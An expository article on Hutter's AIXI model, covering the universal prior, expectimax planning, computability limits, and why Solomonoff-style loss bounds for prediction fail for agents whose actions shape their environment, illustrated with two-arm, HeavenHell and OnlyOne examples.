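# AIXI and the question of loss bounds for agents that act on their environment

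## How AIXI learns and acts

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent acting in a world whose rules it does not know. The agent starts with a belief over every environment that a computer program could generate, giving simpler environments more weight. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under that belief. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, proposed the model in April 2000 and developed it at length in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's belief.

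AIXI combines two older theories. Starting in the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict a sequence of symbols from an unknown source, provided that some program can compute the source's probabilities. Sequential decision theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman in the 1940s and 1950s, describes how an agent that already knows the probabilities should choose actions over many steps. The total error of Solomonoff's predictor is guaranteed to stay below a limit that depends on how complex the source is. It is much harder to determine whether a similar guarantee is possible for an agent whose actions change what happens next, and stating that question properly requires the full definition of the agent.

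### Actions, percepts and histories

In each step, the agent sends an action and the environment then returns a percept. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) assumes that the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, and that rewards lie between zero and some maximum.

The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept from the history and the latest action, and μ is the true environment. The only restriction on an environment is that a percept cannot depend on actions the agent has not yet taken. Most of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents of this kind, assumes that the current state contains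 everything relevant about the past. Hutter drops this assumption and lets the whole history matter. Because the history keeps growing, the agent never faces the same situation twice and cannot simply average over repeated visits.

Legg (2008) illustrates the setup with a coin game in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis under Hutter. In each round, two coins are tossed, and before they land the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. The player wins both 50-cent coins for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and zero and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, guessing two is better. A player who does not know the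 bias has to learn it from the history.

### Value, horizon and discounting

The value of a policy in an environment is the expected total reward it collects there. The time frame must be specified because it can change which of two policies ranks higher. In an example of Legg's, one agent immediately finds a reward of 0.5 and collects it at every step. A second agent spends 90 steps searching, averaging 0.1 per step, and then earns 1 per step. The first agent has the higher total after 100 steps (50 to 19), but the second does after 1,000 (919 to 500).

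One way to settle the time frame is a finite horizon, where the agent counts rewards only up to step m. Another is discounting, where later rewards count for less. Under geometric discounting, the most common form, the reward in step i is multiplied by αⁱ for some α between 0 and 1. The patient agent in the example wins if α is above roughly 0.991. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) covers both cases with one notation, which gives each step t a weight γₜ and requires the weights to have a finite sum. A finite horizon then means weight 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards.

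Both choices have drawbacks. Hutter notes that every discount introduces a time scale, which for geometric discounting is about 1/(1−α) steps. Having no time scale causes a different problem. He describes an environment in which a day of work gives a reward of 0 and a day of holiday gives a reward of 1, but l days of holiday require at least √l consecutive days of work beforehand. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With a longer lifetime it should work longer first, and with an unlimited one it postpones the holiday forever and gets no reward, even if it knows the rules perfectly. Averaging reward over an infinite future does not help much, since any finite stretch of bad behaviour has no effect on the average.

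### Passive and active environments

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls a setting passive if the agent's choices affect how well it does but not the course of events. For example, taking an umbrella does not change the weather, and buying a few shares does not noticeably move the market. In an active setting, the agent's choices also affect what happens next. A chess player can lose a piece and then the whole game through one mistake, and a patient may die from the wrong treatment. Hutter describes the analysis of active settings as "immensely more involved".

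For loss bounds, it is useful to call an environment passive if the agent's outputs do not change later observations, even though they determine the current reward. Legg's strictest class, "totally passive" environments, requires that actions affect no part of the percept, including the reward. This would exclude his own coin game, because a forecaster's reward always depends on the forecast.

In a passive environment, a mistake affects only the current reward. The agent can therefore be greedy, maximizing only the next reward, and Hutter points out that this gives the same choices as maximizing the whole sum. The agent also has no reason to experiment, because its actions don't affect what it observes. In chess, a greedy agent does badly. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a won game, an agent that looks one step ahead has no basis for choosing between moves for almost the entire game,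 so its horizon has to extend well beyond the length of a typical game.

### A prior over all programs

An agent that does not know μ needs some initial belief about what μ might be. AIXI bases this belief on Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of simplicity defined using a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of one million ones has low complexity because a very short program prints it. A typical string of one million random bits has a complexity of about a million because no program much shorter than the string prints it. The complexity K(μ) of an environment is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Using a different universal machine changes K by at most a constant, though that constant can affect how AIXI behaves.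 No program can compute K exactly, but one can approximate it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs.

Solomonoff defined the probability of a string x as the chance that the universal machine's output begins with x when its program is chosen by random coin flips. Any particular program of length ℓ has a chance of 2^(−ℓ), so the probability of x is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output begins with x. The sum cannot exceed 1, because no valid program on this machine is the beginning of another. Short programs contribute most of the sum, so the probability of x is roughly 2^(−K(x)), which is higher for simpler strings. Hutter sees in this definition both Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the observations and Occam's preference for the simplest one.

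The same belief can also be written as a Bayesian mixture, which is easier to work with. The mixture ξ is a weighted average of the predictions of a class of candidate environments, in which each candidate ν has a positive prior weight w(ν). As the history grows, Bayes' rule updates each weight by multiplying the prior weight by the probability ν gave the history and dividing by the probability ξ gave it. This shifts weight toward the candidates that predicted well.

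Suppose, for instance, that a coin is either fair or a trick coin that always lands heads, with weight 1/2 for each. The probability of three heads in a row is 1/8 for the fair coin and 1 for the trick coin. After three heads, the trick coin's weight is 8/9, and the probability of a fourth head under ξ is 17/18. All learning in the theory happens through this reweighting. A universal prior extends it to all computable environments, usually with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)) for each, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

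### From the informed agent to AIXI

Hutter's construction begins with an agent that has nothing to learn. The informed agent, AIμ in the literature, knows μ and picks the policy with the highest value in it. To find the best action it reasons backwards from the horizon. After the last step no more reward can come, so the value there is zero. At any earlier history h, the best achievable value is

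V(h) = max(a) Σ(x) [ r(x) + V(hax) ] · μ(x | ha)

Here max(a) is the maximum over actions a, Σ(x) is the sum over possible percepts x, r(x) is the reward contained in x, and hax is the history h extended by a and x. For each action, the agent adds each percept's reward to the value of what follows, weights the result by the percept's probability, and sums over all percepts. It then takes the action with the highest total. Computer scientists call this an expectimax search. It resembles the minimax search of chess programs, except that an average over percepts replaces the opponent's best reply.

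The second step replaces μ with ξ everywhere. The resulting agent, AIξ, is Bayes-optimal for the class of environments in the mixture. It plans as the informed agent does, but it uses its current belief in place of the true environment and accounts for how future percepts will change that belief. Legg describes this as the step Solomonoff had taken for prediction, applied to agents that act. The agent's actions enter ξ only as inputs, not as evidence about which environment is the true one.

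The third step takes the class to be all computable environments, with a universal prior over them. This agent is AIXI. Hutter writes the whole definition in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from its right-hand end. U is the universal machine, and q is a program that represents the environment. Given the actions a₁ to aₘ, q prints the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The last sum runs over all programs that print exactly this sequence of percepts, and each contributes 2 to the power of −ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length. In step k the first k−1 actions and percepts have already happened, and AIXI learns from them because any program that gets even one past percept wrong drops out of the sum. The formula also covers random environments, because a random environment behaves like a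 mixture of deterministic ones.

The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the horizon m. To its left, sums and maxima alternate in the order in which things will happen. The agent averages over the percept of step k before it picks the action of step k+1, because it will have seen that percept by then. Putting all the maxima first would commit the agent now to a fixed list of actions, while putting all the sums first would have it pick actions as though it could foresee every percept. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, which "arg max" returns. Dividing by the probability of the history would turn the weights into conditional probabilities, but the formula leaves this out because it scales every action's value equally.

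### Two arms

An example with two candidate environments illustrates this kind of planning. The agent has two levers, A and B, and m steps. It knows that A always gives a reward of 0.6. B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns these possibilities weights of w and 1−w. A single pull of B reveals which is true.

If the agent never touches B, it collects 0.6m. Suppose instead that it pulls B first. With probability w it finds a reward of 1 and stays with B, for a total of m. With probability 1−w it gets nothing in the first step and returns to A for the remaining m−1 steps. The expected total is

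wm + 0.6(1−w)(m−1)

With w = 1/2 this comes to 0.8m − 0.3, which is larger than 0.6m when m exceeds 1.5. An agent with one step left therefore pulls A, because the expected reward is 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B. With two steps left it tries B, for an expected total of 1.3 instead of 1.2, and with ten it expects 7.7 instead of 6. Pulling A first gives no information about B, and each step of delay lowers the expected total by 0.2. Under geometric discounting with no final step, an agent with the same belief tries B whenever α is above 1/3.

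The agent tries the uncertain arm because it expects the information to gain it more reward than the trial loses. It needs no curiosity bonus or random moves to do this. Whether it explores depends entirely on its belief w and its horizon m. Trying B increases its expected total reward only if m is greater than 1.5(1−w)/w, so the agent needs at least 14 steps at w = 1/10 and 149 at w = 1/100. With a shorter horizon, it stays with A for good, even if B would have given a reward of 1 every time.

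### Computability and missing probability

No computer can run AIXI, whichever universal machine defines it. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could use it to build an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and 1 forever after it first acts differently. Since this environment is computable, AIXI assigns it some positive weight. As AIXI follows its own policy there, it learns to expect almost no reward from continuing, but it still expects departing to be worth at least that weight. Because AIXI maximizes expected reward, it would eventually depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

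A weaker standard is limit computability, which requires a program that may revise its answer many times before settling on the right one, without any sign of when it has settled. Hutter's 2009 survey described AIXI's actions as computable in this sense, but Leike and Hutter found that AIXI in general is not limit-computable. One obstacle is that deciding whether two actions have exactly equal value is harder than deciding which of two unequal values is larger. Another arises with an infinite horizon, where Hutter's original definition of value counts rewards only in futures that never end. If the definition instead counts every reward received, and the agent may fall short of the best value by some small ε, the resulting agent is limit-computable.

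Futures can end because some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so the mixture has to include them, and the probabilities that ξ gives to the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would if the agent moved, with that probability, into a permanent state with reward 0. Adding a constant to all rewards can therefore change what the agent does, which it could not if the probabilities summed to 1. With non-negative rewards, an informed agent avoids an action that means certain death if some other action has positive value. With negative rewards, it seeks death because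 0 is the best outcome available.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They study another reading, in which it stands for ignorance. The belief then becomes a set of probability distributions, each assigning the missing part differently, and the agent judges a policy by the worst of them. If rewards are non-negative and zero is possible, the worst case is a reward of zero from that point on, and the value is the same as before.

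### The question of loss

In one sense AIXI is optimal by definition, because no policy has a higher expected reward under its prior. Hutter compares this to the standard Bayesian treatment of problems like the two-arm problem, which many regard as optimal even though it depends on a chosen prior. Comparing AIXI with the informed agent shows how much reward it loses by not knowing μ. This loss, called regret, is the reward the informed agent would have collected from the start minus the reward the learner collected. In the two-arm problem with w = 1/2, regret never exceeds 0.6, the loss from one wasted pull, however long the run. But AIXI faces every computable environment, including those in which a single action closes off everything that would have come after it. This raises the question of whether regret is still bounded for a learner that acts.

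## The loss bound for prediction, and what remains of it when the predictor acts

Most of the proof that bounds a predictor's loss also works for a learner that acts. Going through the proof step by step shows exactly where it fails.

### One inequality

Consider a passive environment that produces symbols x₁, x₂, … one at a time, such as the weather on successive days. Before each symbol appears, the predictor uses the mixture ξ to assign a probability to every possible value. The class of candidate environments is countable and includes the true one, μ. The probability ξ gives to a whole sequence is the sum of w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₙ) over this class. No term is negative, so dropping all of them except the one for μ can only lower the sum:

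ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x₁…xₙ)

If μ has a prior weight of 0.01, then ξ gives every sequence at least a hundredth of the probability that μ gives it. Mathematicians call this property dominance. The factor of a hundredth stays the same however long the sequence gets, which is why the total error stays finite on an endless sequence.

When the environment is deterministic, dominance is enough to limit the number of mistakes. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a short argument for a predictor that always predicts the symbol ξ considers most probable. Whenever it is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability ξ assigns to the sequence so far at least halves. That probability starts at 1 and, by dominance, never falls below w(μ). If w(μ) is 2^(−K(μ)), it can halve at most K(μ) times. If μ has a complexity of 100 bits,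 the predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

In a random environment even the informed predictor makes mistakes, so the proof needs a different measure of error. The usual choice is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the next symbol x it is

d = Σ(x) μ(x) ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) )

where μ(x) and ξ(x) are the probabilities of x given everything so far. The divergence is zero if the two forecasts agree and positive otherwise. The probability of a sequence is the product of its step-by-step probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between μ and ξ for the whole sequence is the sum of the logarithms for the single steps. Averaging over the sequences that μ produces, an operation written E, gives the total expected divergence D over n steps:

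D = E[ ln( μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ) ) ] ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

The right-hand inequality comes from taking logarithms in the dominance inequality. Under a universal prior, the bound is K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit of complexity.

The coin from the previous section, which is either fair or always lands heads, shows that the total divergence can reach this limit. Each possibility has weight 1/2, so the limit is ln 2, about 0.693. If the coin always lands heads, ξ gives heads a probability of 3/4, 5/6, 9/10 and 17/18 in the first four tosses, and the divergences are 0.288, 0.182, 0.105 and 0.057. All later tosses together add another 0.061, which brings the total to exactly ln 2, so no smaller limit would be correct here.

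The limit applies to the average over histories, and an unlucky history can exceed it. If the coin is fair but lands heads ten times in a row, the trick coin's weight rises to 1024/1025, and the divergence at the next toss alone is about 3.1. A fair coin does this once in 1,024 attempts on average, rarely enough to keep the average below ln 2.

### Solomonoff's convergence bound

The sum of the squared differences between two forecasts never exceeds their divergence. The expected squared error, summed over all symbols and all steps, is therefore also at most K(μ) ln 2. Solomonoff proved this in 1978, apart from details of how the errors are counted. An infinite series of non-negative terms has a finite sum only if the terms approach zero, so the forecasts of ξ converge to those of μ with probability 1. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) extends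 the theorem from a finite set of symbols to a countably infinite one.

The bound also limits the expected number of steps at which ξ's probability for some symbol is off by more than ε. That number is at most K(μ) ln 2 / ε², or 6,931 steps for a complexity of 100 bits and an ε of 0.1.

However, the bound does not determine when these steps occur. Leike notes that, even on a computable deterministic sequence, the probability ξ gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. One reason is that a program can follow the sequence up to some step t and then depart from it. This takes only about K(t) extra bits, which is very few for some enormous values of t, such as 10^100. At those steps ξ still gives a noticeable probability to a change. Convergence is therefore fast when measured by total error, but the error can take extremely long to become permanently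 small.

### Hutter's loss bound

In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter lets the learner choose an action before each symbol appears. The action and the symbol together determine a loss between 0 and 1. The learner takes the action with the lowest expected loss under ξ, and the informed predictor takes the one with the lowest expected loss under μ. Hutter explicitly assumes that the action does not influence the environment.

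Suppose carrying an umbrella always gives a loss of 0.3, getting wet without one gives a loss of 1, and a dry day without one gives no loss. The best rule is to carry the umbrella if the probability of rain is above 0.3. Let the true probability be 0.35 and the probability under ξ be 0.28. The learner leaves the umbrella at home and has an expected loss of 0.35, which is 0.05 more than the informed predictor's loss of 0.30 from carrying it.

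A small forecasting error can add only a little loss in a single step. The learner chose its action because that action looked at least as good as the alternative under ξ, so its true expected loss can exceed the alternative's by no more than the error in ξ's forecasts allows. Hutter proves that the extra loss in one step is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the forecasts. In the example, this sum is 0.07 for rain plus 0.07 for no rain, or 0.14. The sum is at most √(2d).

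Adding up these one-step limits over n steps gives a bound of √(2nD), which Merhav and Feder had published in a 1998 survey. It keeps growing with the number of steps, even if the informed predictor never loses anything. Hutter's bound replaces the number of steps with the informed predictor's total loss L:

extra loss ≤ 2D + 2√(L·D) ≤ 2K(μ) ln 2 + 2√(L·K(μ) ln 2)

To prove the bound, Hutter first shows that for any positive number A, the learner's expected loss in a step is at most (A+1) times the informed predictor's loss plus (1/A + 2) times the divergence d. Proving this inequality is the laborious part, and he does it by reducing the problem to two possible outcomes. Summing over all steps then gives an extra loss of at most A·L + D/A + 2D. Setting A = √(D/L) minimizes this expression and gives the bound.

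For K(μ) = 100 and L = 10,000, the first term is 139 and the second 1,665, so the learner loses at most about 1,804 more than the informed predictor. If this happens over a million steps, Merhav and Feder's formula allows 11,774. The advantage comes from the low loss rate of the informed predictor, which averages 0.01 per step. Where the informed predictor loses more than half a point per step, the older formula can be slightly better. With the complexity fixed at 100 bits, Hutter's bound grows much more slowly than L:

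| Informed predictor's loss L | Limit on the extra loss | Extra loss relative to L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | – |
| 100 | 305 | 305% |
| 10,000 | 1,804 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 16,790 | 1.7% |

If the informed predictor's total loss is finite, so is the learner's, and if it is infinite, the ratio of the two losses approaches 1. No other predictor can do much better than the learner, because none has a lower expected loss than the informed one.

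Hutter also reports classes and weights for which the bound cannot be improved. The bound is often loose, though, because the square-root term matters most when outcomes are close to a coin toss. Leike considers binary sequences in which each wrong prediction has a loss of 1. If μ's probabilities are always at least ε away from 1/2, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most D/ε. With 100 bits of complexity and ε = 0.1, this limit is 693 extra mistakes, even on an infinite sequence. Results like these led Hutter to call the problem of sequence prediction solved, apart from the computation it requires.

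### Changing the Turing machine

Switching to a different universal machine changes K(μ) by at most a constant, because a program written for one machine also runs on another if an interpreter is placed before it. The interpreter is c bits long for every program, so the switch divides an environment's prior weight by at most 2^c.

That factor may be astronomically large, but only the logarithm of the weight enters the bounds. An interpreter of 1,000 bits adds 693 to the limit on total divergence once, regardless of the length of the sequence. With K(μ) at 1,100 instead of 100, the limit on the extra loss at L = 10,000 rises from 1,804 to about 7,048. This limit still becomes negligible relative to L as L grows, so prediction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine. Leike cautions that the constant can be so large that no useful guarantee for a fixed number of steps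 holds for all machines.

### Prediction with actions as inputs

When the learner acts, each environment gives the probability of the percepts x₁…xₙ for a list of actions a₁…aₙ. The mixture is still a weighted sum, so for any fixed list of actions one can again drop every term except the one for μ. Dominance therefore holds as before, and the rest of the proof follows.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives this version of the proof as the basis for a practical agent modelled on AIXI. For every sequence of actions, the summed expected squared error is at most K(μ) ln 2, the same bound as for a passive predictor. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in this argument.

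The theorem also covers a true environment μ that is not in the class. For any environment ρ in the class, the bound is then ln(1/w(ρ)) plus the total divergence between μ and ρ, so a simple model that is nearly right can replace an exact one. If even the best model differs from μ a little at every step, the total divergence can grow without limit, although the average error per step may still go to zero if the differences shrink over time.

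The proof also holds when the agent's policy chooses each action from the history, rather than the actions being fixed in advance. The probability of a complete history is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts. The policy's part is the same under μ and ξ, so it cancels in their ratio. The limit of K(μ) ln 2 therefore applies to the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. For example, an agent playing chess against an unknown program has the same limit on its total error in predicting the program's replies as a forecaster has in predicting weather of equal complexity.

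### Predicting the value of one's own policy

Because AIXI plans ahead, it has to predict more than the next percept. The expected divergence over the next h percepts is the sum of h expected one-step divergences. Summing this over all starting times counts each step at most h times, so the total is at most h·K(μ) ln 2. For a fixed h, the forecasts of the next h percepts therefore also converge.

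This limits errors about value. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let value be the average reward per step over the next h steps if the agent continues with its policy. The values under ξ and μ differ by at most the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event in those h steps, which is at most the square root of half the divergence. The expected squared errors in value therefore add up to at most (h/2)·K(μ) ln 2 over the agent's whole life. For 100 bits and h = 100 the sum is 3,466, so the error can exceed 0.1 at about 347,000 steps on average, compared with the earlier figure of 6,931 for the next percept alone.

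The calculation breaks down if the horizon grows over time or if the agent values rewards arbitrarily far in the future. Later steps are then counted more and more times, and the total may be infinite. Convergence still holds, but the proof requires a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins. The theorem applies when ξ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ, which dominance guarantees. Under this condition, with probability 1, the largest difference between the forecasts of ξ and μ for any event, including events that depend on the entire infinite future, approaches zero as the history grows. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

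Leike combines this theorem with the relation between forecasts and values. Here a value is a weighted average of the rewards still to come. For every policy and every environment μ in the class, the gap between the value of continuing with the policy under ξ and its true value in μ goes to zero with probability 1 along the history that the policy produces. The result requires bounded rewards and discount weights with a finite sum, but the horizon may grow without limit. Hutter's 2005 book already contained a weaker result, that the expected size of the gap goes to zero.

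The horizon does matter for learners that lack dominance. Leike considers the speed prior, a relative of the universal prior that also penalizes programs for long running times. For environments whose probabilities a program can approximate in polynomial time, the speed prior ensures only that the value error vanishes on average over time. Even that requires a limit on the effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the remaining discount weight. Geometric discounting meets this requirement. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 460 steps contain 99% of the remaining weight, no matter how old the agent is.

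### Actions the agent does not take

All of these results are on-policy: they concern only the actions the agent takes. They imply nothing about how well ξ predicts the consequences of other actions. Leike stresses that an agent can correctly estimate the value of its own policy while another policy is worth much more. If the agent underestimates the other policy, it may never try that policy and never discover the mistake.

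The proof of the loss bound fails here. In the umbrella example, a single forecast of rain determines the expected loss of both actions, and the weather then shows how each would have turned out. In an active environment, each action needs its own forecast. The limit of K(μ) ln 2 covers the forecast for the action the agent takes, but comparing the agent with the informed one also requires a forecast for the action the informed agent would have taken, and the agent receives no data about that action if it never takes it.

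The theorem holds for every sequence of actions, but this does not solve the problem, because each sequence produces its own history. For a sequence that always pulls one particular lever, the theorem applies to a predictor that has already seen what the lever does.

The two-arm problem from the previous section shows how much an agent can lose in this way. Lever A always pays 0.6, and lever B always pays either 1 or 0. Let the agent give a weight of w = 0.01 to the possibility that B pays 1, and let it always look 100 steps ahead. Staying with A promises a total of 60 over those steps. Trying B first has an expected total of

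0.01 · 100 + 0.99 · 0.6 · 99 ≈ 59.8

so the agent pulls A, which teaches it nothing about B. At the next step it has the same belief, again looks 100 steps ahead, and again pulls A. It never tries B.

Now suppose that B gives a reward of 1. The informed agent pulls B at every step and receives 1 each time, while the learner receives 0.6. The learner's regret grows by 0.4 per step, reaching 400 after 1,000 steps and 400,000 after a million. Yet all its predictions about its own future are correct. It expects a reward of 0.6 at each step and receives 0.6, and it correctly values its policy at 60 for the next 100 steps. The divergence between ξ and μ along its history is zero, so the learner uses none of the total divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, that dominance allows. One pull of B would use all of it, and the learner's regret would then stop growing.

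The passive loss bound does not apply here. If loss is 1 minus the reward, the informed agent has zero loss, and the formula would limit the learner's extra loss to 2 ln 100, about 9.2. The learner exceeds this after 24 steps.

Geometric discounting can cause the same problem as the moving 100-step window, although an agent with a single fixed lifetime of 149 steps or more would try B. With w = 0.01, a discounting agent tries B only if its discount factor is above roughly 0.9933, so an agent with a factor of 0.99 stays with A forever. Neither the moving-window agent nor this discounting agent makes an error given its beliefs, because each considers it 99% likely that B gives no reward. B also remains available throughout, so neither agent makes an irreversible mistake.

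The early literature was sometimes optimistic about this gap. Veness and colleagues wrote that AIXI will "rapidly learn an accurate model of the environment and proceed to act optimally". Their theorem establishes only that the agent learns an accurate model of the part of the environment that its actions reveal. The two-arm agent has such a model from the first step but does not act optimally. Hutter took the convergence of ξ as grounds for hope that AIXI's actions would converge to those of the informed agent. Later in the same article, he cautioned that this convergence does not suffice to prove it, and that no active agent can have a loss bound like the one for prediction. In his 2009 survey, he called the convergence results for active agents "much weaker" than the passive ones. The two-arm agent has only two candidate environments, but Laurent Orseau later proved that AIXI, with its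 far larger class, can also stop exploring too early.

A small change to the two-arm problem restores the guarantee. Suppose a screen shows after every step the reward B would have given, whichever lever the agent pulls, so that the agent's actions do not affect what it observes. With the same weight of 0.01, the agent still pulls A first and loses 0.4. It then sees that B gives a reward of 1 and pulls B from the second step on. Its total regret is 0.4 however long it runs, well within the limit of 9.2. Accurate prediction is enough to bound the loss only if the data do not depend on the learner's choices.

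## Why complexity alone cannot bound the loss of an acting agent

Although the two-arm agent in the previous section could have avoided almost all of its loss by trying lever B once, exploring more cannot guarantee an agent a bound like the one for prediction, which depends only on the complexity K(μ) and the informed agent's loss. Hutter showed this with two small examples, HeavenHell and OnlyOne, in his first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

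### HeavenHell

HeavenHell has two possible environments, μ₀ and μ₁. In both, the agent can take action 0 or action 1, and only its first action matters. In μ₀, the reward at every step is 1 if the agent starts with action 0 and 0 if it starts with action 1. In μ₁, these rewards are swapped.

An agent that knows its environment collects m rewards in m steps. Without that knowledge, a deterministic policy starts with the same action in both environments, because there is no history before the first action. If that action is 0, the agent gets nothing in μ₁, and if it is 1, the agent gets nothing in μ₀. Every deterministic policy therefore loses all m rewards in one of the two environments.

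Randomizing can at best halve this loss. If the agent starts with action 1 with probability p, its expected loss is pm in μ₀ and (1−p)m in μ₁. These add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more. Choosing the first action with a fair coin gives an expected loss of m/2 in both environments, and no policy has a better worst case.

The two environments are about equally simple, because changing a program for one to check for a 1 instead of a 0 gives a program for the other. Suppose both have a complexity of 20 bits. The informed agent loses nothing, so the prediction bound would limit the extra loss to 2 · 20 · ln 2, or about 28. But a deterministic agent with a lifetime of a million steps loses a million rewards in one of the environments. Since the lifetime m can grow while K(μ) stays the same, no formula that contains only K(μ) can limit the loss. Adding the informed agent's loss to the formula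 does not help, because that loss is zero in both environments.

In HeavenHell, the agent can incur this loss even though it learns quickly. If it gives each environment a weight of 1/2, it can identify its environment from the first reward, and all its later forecasts are perfect. The total divergence is ln 2, the most that dominance allows for this weight. Unlike the two-arm agent, which never received the observation that would have corrected its behaviour, the HeavenHell agent receives it immediately. But by then it is either in heaven or in a trap, a low-reward state that it can never leave.

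With equal weights, every policy also has an expected reward of m/2, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. AIXI is optimal in the same sense, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that this does not mean it gets the highest reward in every environment. In HeavenHell, a Bayes-optimal agent can lose everything in an environment to which it assigned probability 1/2.

### OnlyOne

In OnlyOne, which has no traps, the agent chooses among the same N actions at every step, where N is large. One action, y*, always gives a reward of 1, and all the others give 0. There is one candidate environment for each possible y*. The informed agent takes y* from the first step on. Any other agent has to try one action after another until it finds y*.

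Until the agent succeeds, every reward is 0, so its history is the same in all the environments it has not yet ruled out. A deterministic policy therefore tries the actions in a fixed order. After N−1 steps, at least one action remains untried, and if that action is y*, the agent has failed N−1 times. Trying the actions in a random order lowers the expected number of failures to (N−1)/2, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected number in every environment.

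Specifying one of N actions takes about log₂ N bits. Some actions, such as a string of zeros, have shorter descriptions, but Hutter leaves these out of the class. K(μ) is then about log₂ N for every remaining environment, and the number of failures is on the order of 2^K(μ).

If there are N = 2^20, or 1,048,576, actions and we ignore the constants, the environment has a complexity K(μ) of 20 bits, and the agent may fail 1,048,575 times. The prediction bound for the same complexity limits the loss to about 28. When K(μ) is 30, the agent may fail about a billion times, while the prediction bound rises only to 42.

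An acting agent can learn much less from a failure than a predictor learns from a mistake. When a Bayesian predictor makes a mistake on a deterministic sequence, the probability that ξ assigns to the data falls by at least half. In OnlyOne, a failure rules out one candidate in a million. After 524,288 failures, half of the candidates are still possible, so the agent has gained only one of the 20 bits it needs. Its forecasts are still accurate, because it expects each attempt to fail and almost all do. If all candidates start with the same weight, the total divergence over those steps is only ln 2.

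A loss of order 2^K(μ) is finite, so an agent in OnlyOne with an unlimited lifetime can eventually match the informed agent's average reward. But Hutter considers a bound of this size vacuous for any realistic lifetime. After 1,000 steps, an agent with 2^20 actions has tried less than 0.1% of them. In the same article, he suggests strings of 2^16 bits as a suitable set of actions. There are 2^65,536 such strings, a number with almost 20,000 digits, and no agent could try a noticeable fraction of them.

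### Two separate obstacles

Different changes would remove the difficulty in the two examples. A screen that shows afterwards what the other action would have given solved the two-arm problem, but it does not help in HeavenHell, because by then the first action has fixed all later rewards. If the reward in HeavenHell depended on the current action instead, the agent would lose at most one reward before switching to the better action.

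In OnlyOne, the agent can change its action at any time, but it lacks information because it learns only whether the action it took was right. If it were shown the right action after each step, as a weather forecaster sees the actual weather after each forecast, it would fail at most once.

| | HeavenHell | OnlyOne with 2^20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards a deterministic policy may lose | all m | 1,048,575 |
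| Rewards a randomized policy may lose, on average | at least m/2 | about 524,000 or more |
| Best long-run average reward a policy can guarantee | 0, or 1/2 on average with a coin toss | 1 |
| Change that limits the loss to one reward | letting the agent choose again | showing the right action after each step |

The figures for OnlyOne assume a lifetime of at least 2^20 steps. The two obstacles can also occur together. For example, a doctor sees only how a patient responds to the chosen treatment, and the patient may die if that treatment is wrong.

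Neither argument depends on how the agent chooses its actions. An agent with unlimited computing power faces the same losses as one that acts at random or one that is not Bayesian. This is why Hutter concludes that such bounds "can hold for no active agent" and does not count the result against AIXI. An agent designed for μ₀ would do perfectly there but lose everything in μ₁. No agent can avoid this risk without a hint about the true environment before its first action, such as advice from a mentor.

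The examples rule out any bound that covers all computable environments and depends only on K(μ) and the informed agent's loss. A bound could still exist if it included other quantities or covered fewer environments, and Hutter's replies take both approaches.

### Hutter's replies

Hutter first suggests a way to use an exponential bound. Let K(μ | h) be the length of the shortest program that computes μ given the history h as input. If h contains most of the information about μ, then K(μ | h) is small even if K(μ) is large. A bound of 2^K(μ) on the total number of errors should then become a bound of about 2^K(μ | h) on the number of future errors.

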